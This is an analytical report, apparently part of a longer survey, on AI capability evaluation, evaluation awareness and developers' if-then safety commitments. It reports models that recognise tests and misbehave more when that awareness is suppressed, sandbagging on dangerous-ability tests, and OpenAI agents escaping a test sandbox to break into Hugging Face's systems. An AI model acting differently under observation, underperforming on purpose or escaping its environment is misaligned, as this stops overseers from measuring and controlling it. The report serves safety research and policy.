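Repeated attempts will not reveal an ability that appears only with a different prompt or different tools. In an early example, chain-of-thought prompting improved GPT-3's results long after OpenAI had trained the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated such gains from published experiments. They expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain, the ratio C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the training computation needed to reach the same score without the improvement.

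Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of answering, compared with before |
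|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions | About 0.3% | Same |

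Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. A 20-fold gain is larger than the 14-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest models. Better elicitation could therefore bring out an ability in one model that had seemed to require the next size up.

These figures are rough, and the researchers had little confidence in any single one. Most are lower bounds, because the published experiments rarely included a plain model that exactly matched the improved one. The gains also depend on the task. Training a model to follow instructions produced no gain on many other language tests. The figure for this training is probably so large because additional pretraining does little to make a base model follow instructions. Testers cannot multiply the gains together, because two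 techniques may fix the same weakness.

### The effect of a larger budget

By 2026, much of the concern about elicitation was about the token budget, which limits how much text an agent can read and write before evaluators stop it. AISI found that success on its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with this budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens also improved results on a set of software engineering tasks by about 25%.

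The news site *The Decoder* reported that AISI ran the experiments on seven benchmarks. It also reported that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, and that newer models benefited more than older ones. AISI found the same pattern when it and Irregular, a security company, gave models larger budgets on some of AISI's private cybersecurity tasks.

When newer models gain more from a larger token budget, testing every model at the same budget can understate progress. Suppose an old model succeeds on 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while a new one succeeds on 50% and 70%. The new model leads by 10 points at the smaller budget and 25 at the larger one. Both figures are correct, but a test at only the smaller budget misses more than half of the larger lead. A safety team that has used the same limit for years so its results stay comparable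 may therefore see slow progress just as models learn to make better use of long attempts. Publishing the whole curve of success rate against budget would avoid having to choose one figure.

### Upper bounds and safety margins

A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or a larger budget. In their review of evaluation methods, *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) therefore conclude that tests can confirm an ability but cannot prove that it is absent. The 3% bound after 100 failures applies only to the success rate in that particular test, and a better prompt could produce a much higher rate.

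A test also fails to give an upper bound when it is too easy. In May 2026, AISI estimated the length of the cybersecurity tasks that recent models could complete with 80% reliability, giving them 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, so the estimates for these models had very wide upper ranges, even though the token budget was small enough to hide some of their ability.

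Evaluators can allow for ability they miss by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. To set its size, a developer has to estimate how far the score could rise with better elicitation. Suppose the developer considers a 50% success rate on some task dangerous and expects people to find improvements equivalent to a 20-fold increase in training computation. The score at which it should act depends on how fast the score rises with training computation. The figures in the table apply if the score follows the logistic curve used earlier for forecasts.

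| Rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in computation | Trigger for a 5-fold gain | Trigger for a 20-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradual) | 33% | 21% |
| 3 (steep) | 11% | 2% |

For a gradual ability, the developer would strengthen its safeguards when the model succeeds on 21% of attempts, but for a steep one it would have to do so at 2%. At that rate, a test of 100 attempts would produce no successes about one time in eight, so the margin is hardest to use for the abilities that appear most suddenly. The developer could instead apply the safeguards to any model that shows the ability at all, but this would sometimes restrict models that never become dangerous.

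### Models that recognise a test

A different problem arises when a model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model with this ability may not act on it, so researchers try to measure the ability and the behaviour separately. Some show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Others train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish tests from ordinary use based on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Others search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

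Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used the question-based method on 12 models and 746 transcripts of tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest release scored highest.

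The trend is less certain than it looks, because scores depended about as much on the method of measurement as on the model. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, while the rise across three OpenAI models was 0.05. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model to reduce this effect. Which AI model had written the replies also accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed. Li and colleagues also had to assume that models answer honestly when asked whether something is a test, which nobody has checked.

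### Does awareness grow with size?

Studies using probes have reached conflicting results on how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, and that developers could use this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined more sizes within single families and found no such law. The table gives his results on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

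| Family | Probe score, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion parameters) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out, partly because its results looked anomalous and partly because other researchers had found that it had seen some test questions in training. Manek checked for this on the dataset that both studies used and found no sign that the models had memorised it. Excluding a family because it breaks the pattern also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Both studies report the best result from any layer of the network, which tends to favour larger models because they have more layers to choose from. Manek's scores for Gemma 2 declined with size despite this bias, which is strong evidence against a universal law.

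A high probe score also does not mean the model can use the information. In Manek's experiments, the smallest Llama 3.2 model had the highest probe score, 0.87, but was right only 51% of the time when he asked it directly.

The clues models use to recognise a test may change with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examined six small open models and found that the smaller ones responded mainly to the prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. If this trend continues in frontier models, a new generation may recognise tests that seemed realistic to the previous one.

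### How awareness changes during training

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed two Olmo 3 models through training, using the checkpoints their developer publishes from each stage. In the base models, a probe could already distinguish tests from real conversations. The signal became stronger after the first stage of fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. However, across the six models in the study, at least 93.9% of answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention it.

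Models can reason about tests increasingly often as reinforcement learning continues. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined how OpenAI's o3 reasoned about grading and oversight. OpenAI reports that this reasoning became more common over part of a training run intended to improve the model's abilities, on tests of both ability and behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found an increase across successive versions of o3. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

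Newer models do not always mention being tested more often than older ones. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of being tested, or it may have mentioned it less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

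### What awareness does to comparisons over time

A model's ability to recognise tests can lower its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and 2% of those it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8.4%. If the next model has the same tendencies but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. A developer might conclude that its safety training had more than halved the problem, although behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

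There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that test awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internals because test awareness increasingly affects purely behavioural tests.

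The evidence is weaker for tests of ability. A model could deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Grey and Segerie report that researchers have got models to sandbag on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on others. These results show that models can sandbag when instructed or specially trained to, but not how often they do it unprompted. A model that is aware of being tested could also score higher, if it uses that knowledge to find the answer. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every result.

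### Which errors make a gradual gain look sudden

The most direct way a test can miss early progress is by allowing too few attempts. If four successive models have success rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, a test with 100 attempts will typically record zero, zero, one and ten successes. The success rate rose tenfold each time, but the first two models look the same as a model with no ability. More attempts would reveal the early progress, although accelerated emergence in the PassUntil experiments suggests that improvement in some abilities really does speed up.

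If testers use equally weak elicitation for every model, an ability usually appears late but no more suddenly. A sudden rise appears when they improve the prompt or tools between releases. A fixed token budget can also create one. If successive models need 20, 13 and 9 million tokens to finish a task and the limit is 10 million, the first two will fail and the third will pass, even though efficiency improved at a steady rate. If many tasks need similar numbers of tokens, models will start passing them at about the same time, so the average score will rise less smoothly than if the tasks' needs varied widely.

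Evaluation awareness is more likely to hide a gain in ability than to exaggerate one. If models did worse on purpose as they became better at recognising tests, their scores could stay flat while their abilities grew. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly when testers built a more realistic test, or after release. Researchers can reproduce the effects of sampling and budgets by retesting the same model under different conditions. This is harder with awareness, because a model that recognises the first test may recognise the second too.

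## How the results are used in safety decisions

Although these tests can miss abilities, developers and regulators use them to decide which safeguards a model needs, and sometimes whether to release it or continue training. Many of these decisions follow from a developer's earlier promise about what it will do if a model has a particular ability.

### If-then commitments

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. A working commitment needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a rule for how often to repeat the test, and a safeguard that applies once a model reaches the threshold.

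The paper's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing such a weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The safeguards must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model's parameters.

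The most direct test would be to ask novices to build the weapon, but nobody can run that test. Researchers could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests use something much easier, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't replace an expert adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be able to. Once its models start to pass, a developer must therefore either apply the safeguards early or pay for a harder test.

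Painter argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that people who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, because it requires no safeguards if the abilities never arrive. Painter, METR's policy director, has also seen companies put more staff into security once they realise that weak security could delay their next model.

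### How often to test

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to train the model without improvements in technique. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set.

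A model can cross a threshold between two tests. To allow for this, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger early, with a sixfold gap in effective compute between the trigger and the level it considered dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and has four times as much effective compute at the next. It would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute as it has then to reach the dangerous level.

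To use this rule, a developer has to know what test score a model would get with one-sixth of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. That score depends on how steeply the ability rises with compute. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate dangerous and sets the trigger at 20%. The table shows what happens to a model that has scored slightly under 20%, if its log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

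| Rise in log-odds per tenfold increase | Increase in compute that takes it from 20% to 50% | Score if retested after a 4-fold increase | Score if retested after a 2-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradual) | 24-fold | 31% | 25% |
| 3 (steep) | 2.9-fold | 60% | 38% |
| 6 (very steep) | 1.7-fold | 90% | 60% |

Testing at fourfold intervals detects the gradual ability in time, but detects the steep one only after it has become dangerous. Testing at every doubling, which Anthropic suggested might be necessary at higher levels of risk, would detect the steep ability in time but not the very steep one.

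Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer a year later. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold gap, and that it could not confidently predict such gaps with its techniques. It considered the risk small as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions in future. The original rule had depended on a kind of forecast that the published trials have not shown to be reliable. Anthropic also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

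The next versions put more of the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of better elicitation. Anthropic would then treat the model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This is sensible because tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, although Anthropic still decided what counted as far enough.

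The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer includes the fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The new rule can cover improvements that effective compute doesn't measure, but it gives outsiders no number they can use to check whether a test is overdue.

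In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Its 2026 policy instead commits it to delaying highly capable models mainly in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

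One of the 2026 thresholds depends on the rate of AI progress. Anthropic would consider it crossed if overall AI abilities improved at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

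### OpenAI's cyber levels, from High to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of ability in cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them;
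- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months, according to the dates in its *Path to Astra* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra and assessments by experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

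Some of the evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra gained control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of an operating system by combining several flaws in it.

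The final step was a judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while the results that OpenAI described in detail concern a few pieces of software. OpenAI said that it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, and it did not name a score that would have been sufficient. This is defensible, since an error in this direction leads to more protection. But a perfect score on ExploitBench leaves no room to measure further progress, and another developer could not apply the same standard to its own model.

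OpenAI's announcements don't mention any forecast before testing that Astra would become Critical, though OpenAI may have made one privately. The closest thing to a public forecast concerns the lower level, High. HackerNoob.tips' *OpenAI Signals Imminent Cybersecurity High Threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex Transforms Defensive Security* (2026) quotes a post of 23 January in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would reach High "soon". The release was less than two weeks away, so he was probably describing a model OpenAI had already built.

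The timing of the tests matters more at Critical than at High, because the safeguards at Critical are supposed to protect development too. The tests on Astra gave warning before release, but only after the model existed. When OpenAI announced its first results in August, it was already using Astra internally and had to pause activities that did not meet its new security requirements.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in, which did not involve Astra, and the early Astra results as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

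The decision to release Astra also depended on tests of its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The second result would be more convincing if OpenAI could show that Astra had not recognised that it was being tested. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

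### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It therefore uses scale to decide which models need testing, not to measure how dangerous they are.

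The Act does not require forecasts of particular abilities, but companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to do something similar. They define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If companies published these estimates in full, researchers could check them against later models. According to AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, Anthropic believes the principles behind voluntary policies like its own contributed to early regulation, such as the EU code and laws in California and New York.

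### The proposal to limit loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed that developers agree on a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not go beyond it until they could understand and monitor their models better. In OpenAI's post, his example of the progress needed is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. Exame (2026) stresses that no such agreement exists, and that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in which Pachocki expects new abilities is not the limit he proposes.

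The proposal is an if-then commitment triggered by a model's loss rather than by a specific dangerous ability. Unlike a threshold for cyberattacks, a limit on loss would apply even to a model whose dangerous abilities nobody had thought of. It would also be hard to get around by training more efficiently. Someone at METR who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted by thezvi, and preferred loss to computation because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation better. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure on which to base limits. Altman suggested that the proposal could help companies keep their promise, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to develop common safety standards.

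Pachocki concedes the main objections. A limit on loss does not cover post-training, which supplied most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies held at the limit would have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so abilities could keep rising even if every company complied. The "other measurements" would have to prevent this, and Pachocki does not say what they should be.

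Comparing companies is also difficult. Reporting bits per byte would correct for different tokenizers, but not for different training data. If the shared test text were code, a company could stay above the limit by training on less code, even if its model was just as capable in biology. Mowshowitz replies that each company's own trend matters most, so the figures are useful even if they cannot be compared between companies at first. That is a good argument for publishing the figures, but a common limit needs comparable ones.

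Low loss is also not dangerous in itself, so any limit on it is somewhat arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A series of limits is harder still to set because the floor is unknown. Suppose the limits were 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and the floor was 0.60. The first step down would remove a third of the avoidable loss and the second would remove half of what remained, so equal steps in loss might allow very different gains in ability.

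These objections are strong against using loss to decide what is safe, but weaker against using it to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy used loss in roughly the second way, as a sign that a model had improved enough to need new tests. It also required tests at set intervals to catch improvements that loss would not show. A rule shared by all developers might require each one to run an agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities whenever its models' loss fell by a certain amount. Each developer would only need to compare its own models.

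### Objections to relying on thresholds

A threshold protects only against abilities that someone foresaw. For this reason, CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* concludes that policies like Anthropic's are not enough to protect society. It recommends adding measures that do not depend on testing for abilities, such as legal liability and controls on AI hardware.

Companies can also disagree about which foreseen abilities need a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch but set no threshold for them. The main table in its July 2026 policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specifically for cyberattacks. Two months later, OpenAI announced its first Critical model in that area.

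The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that the most important risks may not be the ones that receive attention today, but argues that many dangers call for the same safeguards. For example, protecting a model's parameters from theft helps prevent any misuse by a thief, including misuse nobody foresaw. This argument works well for theft but poorly for ordinary access, because a filter that blocks questions about weapons will not stop a user who has discovered a different kind of harm.

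Another objection is that the tests are not good enough for the decisions based on them. Painter noted in early 2025 that the usual argument for a model's safety, that it failed at dangerous tasks, was becoming harder to make. METR had spent months designing research tasks that would take an expert a full working day, and AI agents already did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter wanted outside experts to review whether companies' tests put an upper bound on ability, and suggested that incident reports or the way people use a model might also trigger safeguards. Incident reports can reveal abilities that nobody anticipated, but only after something has gone wrong.

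Defenders describe the commitments as prototypes, and the Carnegie Endowment paper warns that they may not be ready if dangerous abilities arrive within a few years. It also argues that voluntary promises will not be enough in the long run and that regulators will have to enforce them. Uncertainty in the tests is a reason to set thresholds low and demand stronger evidence of safety. It does little to justify abandoning testing, since a developer without tests would know even less about when to act.

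Developers can also move a threshold once a model approaches it. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that commitments written in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. The weakness of this argument is that nobody made those commitments, and it is easy to choose a threshold after seeing what has happened.

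Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would lead only to further tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought early signs of this ability were dangerous enough to require the safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, and a policy that nobody could correct would be worse than one that developers can change. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if developers stated, when they set a threshold, what evidence would persuade them to move it.

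## What a research agenda on emergence and scaling would need to cover

Developers set capability thresholds without knowing how steeply dangerous abilities rise with scale, how far ahead anyone can forecast them, or how many abilities their tests miss. Researchers could investigate all three questions, and several groups have published lists of the work they think is needed.

### The published agendas

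*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. One challenge is that researchers poorly understand how scale affects abilities. The paper's emphasis is scientific, with as much weight on explaining emergence as on forecasting it.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, requested proposals on capability evaluation for policy reasons. It argued that if-then commitments depend on accurate tests and that the tests were not mature enough for this role, citing the International AI Safety Report 2025, which also called current methods of risk assessment immature. The request, which first set a deadline of April 2025, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder tests of dangerous abilities, better access for outside evaluators, and research on how abilities scale.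 Its questions include which improvements to a released model should trigger a new test, and whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones.

METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures offers a narrower agenda. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss what additional data would help to interpret the recent acceleration, so the work depends on what developers disclose. The competing explanations of the acceleration suggest that it would be useful to know each model's loss on several kinds of text, along with its tokenizer, training computation and data mixture.

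According to all of these agendas, evaluators can measure current models much better than they can predict future ones. Anwar and colleagues seek to remedy this with understanding, Open Philanthropy with usable tests and METR with data. Open Philanthropy doesn't say what results would settle its questions on scaling, which matters because researchers can usually find a formula that fits once they have seen the scores.

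### A model series built for forecasting

The forecasting trials included no case in which someone predicted, before training a larger model, that it would have an ability smaller models almost entirely lacked. An open series of models could supply dozens of such cases. The design below uses one architecture, one fixed corpus and 100 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | Seeds | Use |
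|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 20 | Fitting |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 20 | Fitting |
| 2 billion | 200 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 20 | Fitting |
| 4 billion | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 10 | Fitting |
| 8 billion | 800 billion | 3.8 × 10²² | 5 | Forecast, 4-fold gap |
| 16 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 5 | Forecast, 16-fold gap |

The runs would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in total, more than two-thirds of them for the largest size. If a processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that comes to 780,000 processor-hours, or about $1.9 million. Tuning, testing and staff might double that cost, which would still be within Open Philanthropy's range.

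**Tasks.** The organisers would write 60 tasks of widely varying difficulty, each with 50 questions that a computer can mark. They would keep only tasks on which the 4-billion-parameter models succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, including some on which they never succeed. Forecasters could cheat by looking up how existing open models with 16 billion parameters do. To prevent this, the tasks should use invented material, such as a programming language explained in the prompt, and the questions should stay on the organisers' server. Forecasters could request the small models' success rates, their loss on the right answers, and their scores after fine-tuning.

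The organisers would release the four smaller model sizes on 1 June 2027 and stop accepting forecasts on 1 September, before starting the larger runs. Those runs would take about eight weeks on 512 processors. The organisers would publish all the forecasts with the results.

**Scoring rule.** For each task and each of the two larger sizes, a forecaster gives the probability f that a run will succeed on at least 20% of attempts. The score for one run is the Brier score,

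(f − o)²

where o is 1 if the run reaches 20% and 0 if it doesn't. The organisers average this over runs and tasks, separately for each size. Suppose three of the five largest models acquire an ability. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24 and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.49. The rule therefore rewards a forecaster who recognises that the outcome depends partly on chance.

Each forecasting method should be compared with a constant forecast. If 30% of the outcomes turn out to be successes, forecasting 0.3 every time would give a mean squared error of 0.21. A method that scored 0.14 would remove a third of that error. With 60 tasks, the sampling error on the difference would be roughly 0.03 (if the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks), so luck would be an unlikely explanation. That result would mean that small models can provide usable warning of abilities they mostly lack. If no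 method beat the constant forecast over the 16-fold gap but some did over the 4-fold gap, developers would know roughly how far ahead they can forecast. If none beat it over either gap, developers would do better to spend the money on more frequent tests.

Keeping the corpus fixed makes the results easier to interpret but the experiment less like real development. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and corpora from different years. They estimated that between 2019 and 2025, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in training computation, and better models and training methods to a 3.7-fold increase. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and suspect that data quality matters less for larger models. Even so, a forecasting method that works only while the data stays fixed could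 miss a large source of progress. Retraining the four smaller model sizes on a second corpus would add about 14% to the computation and show whether the fitted curves change.

### A public record of developers' forecasts

A 16-billion-parameter model is much smaller than frontier models, so developers would also need to register forecasts for their own models. Before each large training run, a developer could give its predictions for 20 named abilities to an independent body, which would keep them sealed until the model's release. The work might need only a few staff. The main obstacle is that a developer gains little from publishing its mistakes unless its competitors publish theirs too.

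Ten releases would produce 200 forecasts. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one in ten of the abilities that a developer gave a 10% chance should have appeared. These would be weaker evidence than 200 independent forecasts, because a better training method can raise many abilities at once and make all the forecasts for one release wrong. It would probably take several developers and a few years to tell whether the forecasts are reliable.

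### Reinforcement learning and computation at use

A series of base models leaves out the later training that produced much of the recent progress. IT之家 gives the figures Kaplan used to make this point. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
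| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

To find out whether such gains are predictable, researchers could take three of the 16-billion-parameter models and train each with reinforcement learning until this stage had used as much computation as pretraining. They would save checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of that amount, and test each with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens per answer. Forecasters would submit their predictions before seeing any results past the 10% checkpoint. The computation would cost about $0.8 million at the price above, but probably several times as much in practice, because models use processors less efficiently when they write long answers.

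A useful standard would be an average error below 5 points at the final checkpoint, on tasks unlike those used in training. Meeting it would also help answer Open Philanthropy's question about when to retest, since a developer could calculate how much more training is likely to take a model past a trigger. The hardest problem is that companies keep their best training methods private, so a curve from an open method may not apply to theirs.

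### Internal signs that come before an ability

In the grokking experiments, an internal measure changed well before the test score did, but the researchers defined that measure only after analysing the fully trained network. A fairer test would define the measure on some models and try it on others. The model series suits this because, at some sizes, a few seeds will probably acquire an ability and others won't.

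One team would study the 4-billion-parameter runs, fine-tuning them where necessary to bring out an ability, and publish a measure of the mechanism it finds. A second team would calculate that measure at every checkpoint of the larger runs without seeing any test scores. To count as a warning, the measure should cross a preset threshold while the model still succeeds in under 1% of attempts. The crossing should also come early enough that training computation at least quadruples before the success rate reaches 20%. The measure should give a false alarm in fewer than one in ten of the runs that never acquire the ability.

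The work would need little compute because the models would already exist. The obstacles are the skilled labour it would require and the possibility that nobody will find a clear mechanism for anything much more complicated than addition. A failure would be informative only if the team had found the mechanism and it gave no warning.

### Making loss comparable across developers

Tokenizers are the easier part of this problem. Taylor and McCoy measured the perplexity of open models from five families on WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia text. To put a model with tokenizer B on the same footing as one with tokenizer A, they used

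adjusted perplexity = (perplexity of B)^(n_B/n_A)

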